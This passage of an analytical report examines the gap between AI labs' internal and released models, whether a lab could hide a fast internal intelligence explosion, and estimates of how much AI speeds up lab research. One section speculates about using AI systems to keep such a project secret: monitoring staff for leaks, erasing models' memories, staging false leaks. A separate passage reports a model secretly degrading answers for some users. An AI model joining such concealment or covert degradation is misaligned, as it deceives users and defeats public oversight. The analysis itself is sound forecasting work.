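Suppose a company's staff start using a model in January, the company releases it in May, and an open-weight model matches it in September. The open-weight gap, measured from public release, is four months, but someone who relies on open-weight models is eight months behind the company's staff. If the company had instead released the model the following January, and an open-weight model had matched it that May, the gap would still be four months, but the staff would have had a 16-month head start.

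If closed companies held back their best models while open-weight developers kept improving, the gap between the two groups' released models would shrink. Observers would conclude that open-weight developers were catching up, even though the best models inside the closed companies might be moving further ahead.

How large this effect would be depends on how open-weight developers make progress. Buck thinks they probably rely substantially on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can't easily do that with a model it can't use, so if a closed company delayed a release, the open-weight model would be delayed too. He adds that distillation makes open-weight developers look closer to the closed companies than they are, because a model can copy abilities without its developers having matched the methods that produced them.

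The gap also varies by date and skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The open-weight gap still matters to people who need to run a model on their own computers, such as researchers who want to study its internals. For them, it adds to the release lag. Anthropic's customers waited 15 weeks for a model of the Mythos class. At the average gap of four months, users of open-weight models would have waited until about October for one as good as Fable 5, more than seven months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview.

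## Would a company hold back its best research models, and could it keep them secret?

Companies chose most of the lags described so far. The length of future lags depends largely on what a company gains by keeping a model to itself. Outsiders may know about the model before its release, depending on how much the company can hide.

### What a company gains by holding a model back

Stix and colleagues expect the biggest gain to come from automating AI researchers, an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers. They imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. The income from selling access to the model might look small by comparison.

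But a company can sell a model and use it for research at the same time, because a model is software. It has to choose only if it doesn't have enough chips for both, or if some customers would use the model in ways that hurt the company.

Chips are scarce. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing to go public, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* (2026) warns that Anthropic might have to limit usage if new data centres open late. Still, a shortage leads more naturally to high prices than to secrecy. If an hour of running the best model is worth $30 to the company's own research, the company still gains by selling that hour to a customer who will pay $40. Customers lose access altogether only when research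 is worth more than any of them would pay, which is a prediction about much more capable models.

A better reason to hold back is that a competitor that buys access can distil the model or use it for its own AI research. Stix and colleagues argue that if the first company to reach AGI will take most of the market, the leaders may prefer to sell nothing close to their best until they have a "champion" that no rival can catch up with.

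The closest thing to a real case is Anthropic's handling of Fable 5. The company secretly weakened the model's answers for users it detected doing research on language models, and began openly restricting help with frontier AI development only after a backlash, according to *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* (2026), a newsletter issue from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's stated reason was safety, which the newsletter's writer found unconvincing. A company that can do this has less need to withhold a model completely, because it can sell the model to nearly everyone and still deny competitors the use that would help them most.

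A company might also hide its progress so that rivals don't speed up in response. Daniel Kokotajlo used to think announcing AGI milestones would speed rivals up, but in his essay for the AI Futures Project he writes that he now expects them to race about as hard as they can whatever they hear. If he is right, hiding progress does little to hold rivals back, though a company's leaders may not agree with him. Any claim that this motive shaped what companies did in 2025 or 2026 is conjecture.

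Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (2026) argues on commercial grounds that a company with a narrow lead might do better to keep its best model and use it to build software that competitors can't match. A company far ahead should instead sell its models at a high markup. In the newsletter's view, OpenAI and Anthropic had narrow leads in July 2026.

This is nearly the reverse of Buck's view that close competition forces quick releases. Big Technology's scenario involves a company that wants to profit from products, while Buck's involves one that mainly wants faster research. Big Technology conceded that its scenario might be unlikely, and reported that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had rejected the idea that week, saying he wanted to put the best AI "in everyone's hands".

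Fear of misuse is the reason for withholding a model that has the most evidence behind it. According to Constantin's *"I take responsibility"* (2026), Anthropic gave this reason for withholding Mythos Preview, and Amodei later defended the delay, which he counted as four months, as a safety decision. OpenAI had done something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) recounts that OpenAI first withheld the model, then released larger and larger versions, and published the full one that November after the feared harms had failed to appear. Other companies released their models with safeguards instead, until the arrival of models with serious hacking skills led to withholding again.

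According to Long (2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's call for a pause, critics see the restrictions on Mythos as a way to show off its power while refusing to sell it. Outsiders can't tell from a company's actions whether it is holding a model back for safety or for advantage. It gets the same head start in research either way, so the motive hardly affects the size of the capability gap.

A cautious company widens the gap if it delays a model's release, but not if it delays training. At a speed-up factor of 2, holding a finished model for two extra months widens the gap by four months of progress at the old pace, because staff keep working with the model. Pausing training for two months adds nothing, because staff have to wait too. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security after one of its models hacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).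 Anthropic also delayed training, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

Fear of governments could push a company either way. Kokotajlo thinks the leaders of an AGI project would hide it partly because they feared a shutdown or a public backlash. In 2026 the known pressure came instead from a government that already knew about a model. The Information (2026) reported that Altman told staff OpenAI would first give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for a staggered release. According to a Chinese summary by Wallstreetcn (2026), Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in August that politics had become a new bottleneck on AI progress, and that the gap between public and internal models was widening while companies kept using their newest models to build the next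 ones.

Companies also keep some models internal for more mundane reasons. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff "heavily" used a model it called Model 2 for coding, agent work and generating data. The model appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5, but the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never means to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Preparing a model for millions of customers takes work, and a company may reasonably skip that work if a better model is coming soon. The exploratory version can still speed up research in the meantime.

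### What a company gives up

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 percent from the previous quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing growth for Anthropic. He blames a period of lower model quality, when customers disliked several versions of Opus, worried about how Fable handles their data, and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, a company that doesn't sell its best models quickly loses business to rivals.

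At that quarter's rate, $800 billion is about twelve years of sales. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it can't pay for the computing it has promised to buy without selling a lot or raising a lot more money. The same would be true of any company buying chips on this scale, which is the strongest reason to expect AI companies to keep selling good models.

Investors may be more willing than customers to let a company hold back its best models. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's filing presents "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds better AI, as the core of the business plan, and warns that the company will lose to its rivals without it. People who buy shares on that basis have accepted that the best models are mainly for internal use. They would also find it hard to overrule the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special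 share, held by a company the founders own, with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.

A successful public product also helps a company hire, according to the 2025 forum post on secret intelligence explosions, although this matters less as AI systems take over more of the work. User feedback may remain a reason to release for longer. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026) argues that public use would help the whole industry improve alignment by trial and error. Users find failures that a company's own testers don't think to look for. Kokotajlo mentions, but doesn't expect, a future way of training that needs millions of real conversations, which a company couldn't get without releasing something.

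Despite these drawbacks, a company doesn't have to release its *best* model. It can earn revenue, impress recruits and learn from users with its second best, as long as its rivals aren't selling something better. That seems to be roughly what was happening by November 2026. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. Some people at the companies wanted to reserve future top models for internal use permanently, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is vague. But in the replies Mills reports, Anthropic's spokesperson said "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and neither company disputed that such models existed.

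Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, says it has one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that it will probably keep every earlier model to itself, including any that others might call AGI. The start-up is too small to show what companies with hundreds of millions of users would do, but it shows that investors will sometimes fund a company with nothing to sell.

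### Could the staff keep quiet?

A company can easily hold back a model while publicly acknowledging that it exists, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Keeping the model secret is harder because the staff who use it know about it.

The chance of keeping a secret depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose each person who knows independently has a 0.5 percent chance of telling an outsider in any given month. If *n* people know for *T* months, the chance that nobody tells is 0.995 raised to the power *nT*.

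| People who know | Months | Chance that nobody tells |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 30 | 6 | 41% |
| 30 | 3 | 64% |
| 10 | 6 | 74% |

The 0.5 percent figure is invented, and people don't decide independently whether to talk. A frightening incident could persuade half a team to talk in the same week, while loyalty or fear of prosecution could keep the whole team silent. But the table shows that 30 people could quite possibly keep a secret that 300 would have almost no chance of keeping, and that a short intelligence explosion is easier to hide than a long one.

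The forum author replies to the objection about leaks that AI workers will reduce the number of people who know the secret. A handful of scientists could direct thousands of AI systems, which can't leave the building or meet a journalist, and whose memories the company can erase. Other AI systems could watch staff computers for signs of a leak. Each team could see only its own part of the work, with AI assistants passing along only the information people need for their jobs. A commenter added that a company could even arrange false leaks so that nobody would believe a true one. All of this is speculation, and it assumes that companies train their AI systems to keep such secrets. Kokotajlo lists as an unsettled question whether an AI system should report its own makers if it finds evidence of wrongdoing.

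In 2026 the labs were still a long way from this. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering in August, but that people closely directed most of the work. Until AI does nearly all the research, limiting the best model to 30 people slows the company down, because everyone else has to use a worse one. A company therefore has to wait until late in the process, when few human researchers are left, to keep its best model fully secret without slowing down much.

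Mills had two dozen sources, which suggests that information leaked easily in 2026. Buck notes that some AI companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, but he thinks that gossip might dry up during an intelligence explosion.

A leak doesn't help much if nobody believes it. The forum author expects people to dismiss a claim such as "our AI is massively speeding up research" as more hype, since companies and their fans have made so many similar claims. A report that an AI had caused real harm would be more convincing, as would copies of the model's research or a large enough set of internal messages. But an employee who takes documents runs a much greater risk than one who talks to a reporter, and legal protection for both varies by place.

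### Could the buildings or the money give it away?

Satellite photographs, which anyone can buy, show how big a data centre is and perhaps how much power it uses. They don't show whether the chips are answering customers' questions or running experiments, because the same hardware does both. A company would also have built most of its data centres before an intelligence explosion began, so observers would see no sudden change when the explosion started.

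In principle, an outsider could estimate how many chips a company uses internally by subtraction. If the company has a million chips and its customers need only 300,000, it must be using the other 700,000 for something else. But the outsider would need to know how many chips each model takes to run and how much customers use it, and companies publish neither in enough detail. The company could also serve most customers with a small model that needs few chips even under heavy use. A large unexplained remainder would be suspicious, but it could come from an ordinary training run rather than a breakthrough.

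Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* raises the same difficulty in connection with arms control. The essay supports giving the world the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. In the passage Long quotes, the company warns that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, that they use general-purpose equipment, and that anyone who secretly continues while others pause could take the lead. The essay is about cheating on an agreement, but hiding a training run from the public, who have no right to inspect anything, is at least as easy as hiding it from inspectors.

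Raising money reveals somewhat more. Investors want to know what they are paying for, and a company with publicly traded shares has to tell everyone what it tells them. That is how outsiders learned how central self-improving AI is to Anthropic's plans. But a business plan doesn't show how far the company has got with it, and a company with enough cash needn't raise more when disclosure would be awkward. In 2025 the forum author guessed, from what he called a naive extrapolation, that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Anthropic's $131 billion is more than that, although the company has promised much of its future spending to its computing suppliers. A company could also pay its bills by selling weaker models, or find a government willing to fund it.

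### The Manhattan Project comparison

Foreign intelligence services would probably find out about a secret intelligence explosion. The forum author lists this among the objections to the scenario, since a government has less reason to insist on secrecy if its main adversary already knows. Kokotajlo accepts that China's government would find out about a secret AGI project, but thinks the American public would still be in the dark. He compares it to the Manhattan Project, which managed to stay hidden from Congress, partly because its leaders feared Congress would cut off its funding, but failed to keep the secret from the Soviet Union.

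A secret can leak to some people and stay hidden from others. Spies look for secrets full time, while legislators have hundreds of other subjects to attend to. A foreign government that discovered an AGI project might also prefer to say nothing, because an announcement could expose its sources. Nor does a large workforce necessarily mean that many people understand what is going on. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were building.

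The comparison is weaker as a forecast for AI companies, though. The Manhattan Project was a wartime military programme with press censorship, and it had no customers and no competitors for its staff. An AI company in 2026 sells a new product every couple of months to customers who notice whether it is any good, and its engineers take their knowledge with them when they move to rival firms. The Manhattan Project wasn't completely secret from Congress either, because officials briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944.

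Kokotajlo doesn't expect a company to keep the secret from the White House. If it hid the project from the president and an employee then revealed it, the government might shut the project down. If the president already knew and approved, he would be more likely to treat the employee as a traitor. The federal government's request about GPT-5.6 fits this account in that officials knew about the model before the public did. But it is a poor example of secrecy, because the press reported the request almost at once and the limited release that followed was public.

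If Kokotajlo is right about who finds out, secrecy does little to protect a company from the adversary that officials most often cite to justify it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) acknowledges that keeping a model's existence secret provides "some degree of security through obscurity". That probably helps against criminals, who have to know that a model exists before they try to steal it, but it helps much less against a state that already has people inside the company.

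### Full secrecy and partial opacity

Under full secrecy, outsiders don't know that a model exists. Under partial opacity, they know it exists but not how its maker uses it or how much difference it makes.

The forum author argues that full secrecy could work but thinks it somewhat unlikely, and the events of 2026 support that judgement for now. Employees talked, Anthropic described its own unreleased models, and the share sale put its plans on the public record. However, this evidence can't include secrets nobody has discovered, and some older secrets came out only after the fact. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee's later statement that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released six months after that. They also note that OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a system that generates speech, in late 2022 and made it public only in early 2024. But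 these systems were modest, and far fewer people were watching the companies then.

Partial opacity is much easier to achieve, and it already exists with Model 2. Anthropic told the public that the model existed, that staff used it heavily, and that it brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Outsiders can't calculate from this how much faster research went. Anthropic itself was less sure than before, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. Some of the opacity would therefore remain even if the company were more open, because it doesn't fully know the answer either.

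The proof of the Riemann hypothesis left outsiders in a similar position. Everyone knew that an unreleased version of Claude had found it, so the model's existence wasn't secret. But they couldn't tell from the proof how many experiments the model was running each day, or whether the next model would arrive in two months or six.

Progress can be gradual inside a lab and sudden outside it even if the company keeps only some things secret. Suppose a company announces that its staff use a better model than the one it sells. That could be true whether the speed-up factor is 2 or 4, but in the earlier example outsiders get eight months of warning if it is 2 and two months if it is 4. An official who reads the announcement would learn that there is a gap, but not how long they have to prepare.

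Knowing about the gap makes the surprise smaller. Anyone who read Mills's article on 24 November had good reason to expect a big gain from the next model, or to ask why it hadn't appeared. Full secrecy would therefore produce a larger jump than partial opacity, which mainly surprises people who don't follow AI news closely or who took the companies' past pace as a guide. But partial opacity needs no conspiracy and very little effort, since a company only has to leave its research speed unmeasured or unpublished.

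## How fast is AI speeding up research inside the labs, and is the rise gradual?

How much a release lag matters depends on the speed-up factor, which few people outside the labs have been able to measure. In the most thorough attempt, METR assessed Anthropic and estimated a factor of about 2 in October 2026. That estimate is very uncertain, and people who accept it still disagree about how much of the rise comes from AI and how long it can continue.

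### What METR measured

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which the team used mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team didn't try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own test scores and its staff's explanations of them.

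Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Gains on these tasks may not carry over to other kinds of work, such as deciding which experiment a lab should run next.

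The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both versions use item response theory, which estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model so that the difference between them best predicts which models pass which tests. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

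The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. That assumption matters because ability has no natural unit. If a new model solves twenty tasks that its predecessor failed, the size of the gain depends on how much harder those twenty were than the rest, and analysts can only estimate that from which models passed them. METR's estimates under other assumptions ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

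The problem gets worse as models improve. Once models pass nearly every test, the measured gap between the strongest ones depends on the few hard tests that remain. Bot Mutiny lists this saturation among METR's own caveats. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, had the same difficulty with public models and titled their November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

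When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, perhaps because the company had a slow stretch before late 2025, so part of the 1.9 would be catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores misleading. Readers can't choose between these explanations without Anthropic's data.

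The old pace in METR's comparison was already fast. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024, around the time that labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so its "twice as fast" comes on top of that earlier near-doubling. The earlier acceleration also shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace without AI doing much of the research, since the amount of code each Anthropic engineer produced had not yet started to rise in 2024.

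### Why it matters when a model's clock starts

METR dated each Anthropic model by when most staff could first work with it, which put unreleased and public models on the same timeline, as Brinsa explains. Using these dates instead of release dates can change the measured pace because the lag before release differs between models. If the lag were always the same, the whole curve would only move earlier. A chart of releases would also omit models like Anthropic's Model 2.

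An analyst has to date every model by the same event, either its release or its internal deployment. Suppose a lab works at a steady pace and releases each model two months after deploying it internally. If the analyst dates last year's model by its release and this year's by its internal deployment, twelve months of progress seem to take ten, and the lab appears to have sped up by 20 percent.

According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, a small change relative to the range of 1.1 to 2.9. The added models matter more for the shape of the curve, because the later unreleased ones are the evidence against a single step at Claude Mythos Preview. Only insiders had that evidence until METR published some of it in November.

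Even a correct date leaves out how much more computing power staff have than customers. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing than outsiders do. That number is rough, but a lab that can run thousands of copies of a model on its own research gets more from it than a customer who pays for one copy.

### How much of the rise comes from AI?

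METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, in METR's judgement, AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80 percent. This was a subjective guess, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. If the estimate is right, AI alone raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8.

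One researcher gives a plausible explanation of how AI speeds up research. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Now that AI writes the code, they try far more of them.

But somebody has to run those extra experiments on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which

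software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers *K* times more productive, they have *K* times as many ideas ready to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them *K* times as many chips. If it does, software improves *K* times faster, with 55 percent of the gain, measured in logarithms, coming from labour and 45 percent from chips. Applying the 55 percent share to METR's 80 percent leaves 44 percent for AI.

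METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this, because the chips that train the final model and the chips that test ideas come from separate budgets. A more serious weakness in Tadepalli's argument is its assumption that Anthropic could get that many more research chips. Chips were scarce in 2026, and Anthropic couldn't use the ones it gave to research for training or rent them to customers. If it added fewer than *K* times as many research chips, AI's share goes back up.

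The dispute is partly about how to split the credit between AI and chips. If Anthropic bought more research chips only because AI had given it more experiments worth running, AI is the underlying cause of both gains. The split still matters a great deal for a forecast, because a better model is available to every researcher on the day it arrives, while more chips take money and construction. A speed-up that needs both therefore can't compound as quickly as one that needs only better models.

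### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra's reasoning from METR's doubled pace to a much larger uplift for researchers has three steps, and each adds an assumption.

Cotra starts with what makes a model capable, its *effective compute*, which is the amount of computing used to train it multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use that computing. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. Let *c* be the yearly growth that used to come from training compute and *a* the growth that used to come from algorithms, both measured in doublings. To double the old pace of *c* + *a* with *c* unchanged, algorithms have to supply 2(*c* + *a*) − *c*, which is 2*a* + *c*, or 2 + *c*/*a* times what they used to. If the two sources contributed equally, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. If training compute contributed half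 as much as algorithms, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, but then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step squares that figure, which gives four to nine times the labour. It assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, that their contributions multiply, and that experiment compute follows its previous trend.

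The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Each improvement takes more work than the last, and in the past, hiring and new chips made up for this and kept the pace steady. A lab moving twice as fast needs more than hiring and new chips can provide, and AI has to supply the rest. Cotra guesses that after several months at this speed, the uplift needed may be about 10, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

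Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in this sense to a bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days of thinking, reading and typing while one day passes outside. This isn't the same as turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely do ten times the work of one.

The result is very sensitive to METR's starting figure. Running the first two steps on the different estimates, with training compute contributing between half as much as algorithms and the same amount, gives:

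| Overall speed-up | How much faster algorithms must improve | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6 to 9 |
| 2.9 | 3.9 to 4.8 | 15 to 23 |

METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 corresponds to researchers working anywhere from a third faster to twenty times faster.

The assumption about experiment compute matters just as much. If Anthropic increased its research chips in proportion to its researchers' productivity, as Tadepalli supposes, then tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes three times the labour and three times the chips, so the uplift needed would be about 3 instead of 9.

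### What staff say and what the code shows

Anthropic's staff report an average uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's figure. The average comes from informal Slack polls in October, in which people voted with emoji on how much the company's best internal model sped them up. METR regarded the result as very loose evidence.

Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be unreliable. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". When the company later reported that staff thought Mythos Preview made them about four times more productive, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. In a 2025 METR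 trial, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Tools are far better now, and almost nobody thinks they still slow engineers down, but the trial shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

AI can also speed up a task by more than it raises the value of the work. If AI lets a researcher make a chart in an hour instead of two days, the task goes many times faster, but perhaps nobody would have bothered to make the chart otherwise. METR (2026) surveyed AI users that spring and asked about speed and value separately.

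Code output is a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged an average of 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this could mean for research. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with coding, and that research output is the product of coding and other work, each raised to the power of its share of the job. If coding output rises by a factor *M* and coding was a share β of the job, the uplift is *M* to the power β. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, that is about 2.8.

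Kwa found that the uplift is between 2.75 and 2.9 whether or not more code can easily make up for less thinking. If thinking is a tight bottleneck, researchers would have shifted their time away from coding, so to produce 8 times the code they would have had to code more than 20 times faster, which frees a lot of time to think. If code substitutes easily for other work, they would have spent most of their day coding and needed to code only about 5 times faster. The two results are close partly by luck, because the estimate happens to be insensitive to this assumption when output rises by a factor near 7.4.

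The estimate depends much more on the share of time spent coding. The same formula gives 1.9 if that share is 30 percent and 4.3 if it is 70 percent. Kwa chose 50 percent because it was roughly the middle of what the people he asked thought reasonable.

Kwa also tested lower values for the new code. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer programs. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, the real increase is 4.4 times and the uplift is about 2. If half of the remaining code is also nearly worthless, the real increase is about 2.2 times and the uplift is 1.5. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and says that others at METR disagree with him. His main estimate of 2.8 assumes that AI doesn't help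 at all with thinking, planning or writing. If AI makes that work even 1.3 times faster, the estimate rises to 3.2.

Kwa's figure and Cotra's are closer than they look, because his covers only coding agents and is for the spring, before the models that staff were using in October. Applying Cotra's first two steps to his uplift of 2.5 to 2.8 gives an overall speed-up of roughly 1.3 to 1.5. That is well short of a doubling but consistent with a doubling a few months later. The polls also rose, from about 4 in March to about 12 in October. If staff overestimated their uplift by the same proportion both times, and Kwa is right about the spring, the October figure would be 7 or 8, inside Cotra's range of 4 to 9. The two polls used different questions and methods, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

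### What agents do without people

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published in September 2026, reports that the company's agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If an agent's day produced as much as a person's, OpenAI would get about four times the work from the same staff. But extra workdays done in parallel add less than the same amount of time added to each researcher's day, for the reason Cotra gives about teams of ten, so the uplift could be well below 4. The figure also doesn't measure whether the work was worth doing.

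In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The change is recent, since a share can't exceed 100 percent and this one must therefore have been 1 percent or less at the start of the year. OpenAI evidently thinks coding agents are worth moving that much compute away from experiments.

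Agents working alone have had less impressive results in tests. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, their best attempts reached 15 percent of an improvement that people had made. In NanoGPT-Bench, coding agents given a months-long research task recovered only 9.3 percent of the progress people had made, and they did so mostly by adjusting settings, according to a summary on the site Backlist.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two trials that were closer to real research. In each, agents got the central question of a good unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and that paper's authors graded their work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the results were preliminary evidence that agents can't yet carry out open-ended research by themselves.

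These results are consistent with those of METR, which also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers reported "signs of life". An agent that discovers 15 percent of an improvement alone can still let the person who discovers the rest work several times faster, because researchers spend most of their week on the parts that agents do well. The same tests suggest that the present speed-up would stall if AI only ever did the engineering, because researchers' judgement would become the limit once coding took almost no time. If half the job is coding, as Kwa assumes, and more code can't easily replace ideas, the uplift could never go above 2.

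That limit may already be loosening. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic test of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. Choosing between options at one point in a project takes some judgement, though it is much easier than running the project.

### Has the rise been smooth?

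This report's argument depends on staff seeing small steps, and the quarterly code figures are the closest thing to a record of what they saw. Code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa links the large rise in the first quarter to Mythos Preview, but the dates suggest that the model caused only part of it. Staff got general access on 24 February, so they had it for 36 of that quarter's 90 days. If output had stayed at 2.5 until then, it would have had to jump to almost 11 for the quarter to average 5.8, and then drop back to 8. Output was probably already climbing in January and early February, as people learned to use the models they had.

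The rise in capabilities looks less smooth. Anthropic's trend line for its best models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, rose 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which customers got in April, was within a point or so of the old trend. Unless staff were already using much better intermediate versions before February, Mythos Preview was a large step for them too.

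The help that researchers got from AI seems to have risen fairly steadily over three quarters, while the models improved with at least one big jump. Both can be true because people take time to change how they work when a much better model arrives. Research speed then rises more gradually than model capability, so staff could plausibly experience the acceleration as gradual even if individual models surprised them.

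Revenue is a poor guide for outsiders to the pace of research in any one lab, because combined revenue growth can speed up even when no single company's does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing steadily at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10, so the total sped up mainly because Anthropic was becoming a larger part of it.

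### Would it stay smooth?

Cotra thinks acceleration could compound extremely fast, because better models speed up the researchers who build the next ones. A naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reaches a similar date and quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. All three extend a trend that is about a year old.

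Whether the trend bends upwards or flattens depends on a race between two quantities. Each improvement makes the next one quicker to find, and each improvement is also harder to find than the last. Suppose the first step takes six weeks, and every step makes research 25 percent faster. If every step also needs 10 percent more work than the one before, each takes 12 percent less time than the last. If it needs 35 percent more work, each takes 8 percent longer. A further case keeps the 10 percent figure but assumes that two weeks of every step are a training run that never gets any shorter. The numbers are invented, and the table gives the weeks needed for each group of ten steps:

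| | Steps 1–10 | Steps 11–20 | Steps 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step needs 10 percent more work | 36 | 10 | 3 |
| The same, with two weeks of every step fixed | 44 | 27 | 22 |
| Each step needs 35 percent more work | 87 | 188 | 405 |

If no part of a step takes a fixed amount of time, the steps get so short that any number of them fits into 50 weeks. Real research can't keep that up for long, because experiments take time and chips are finite. If two weeks of each step are fixed, the lab still speeds up, but only to about three times its initial pace. If the work grows by 35 percent with each step, progress slows down even though AI makes research faster at every stage.

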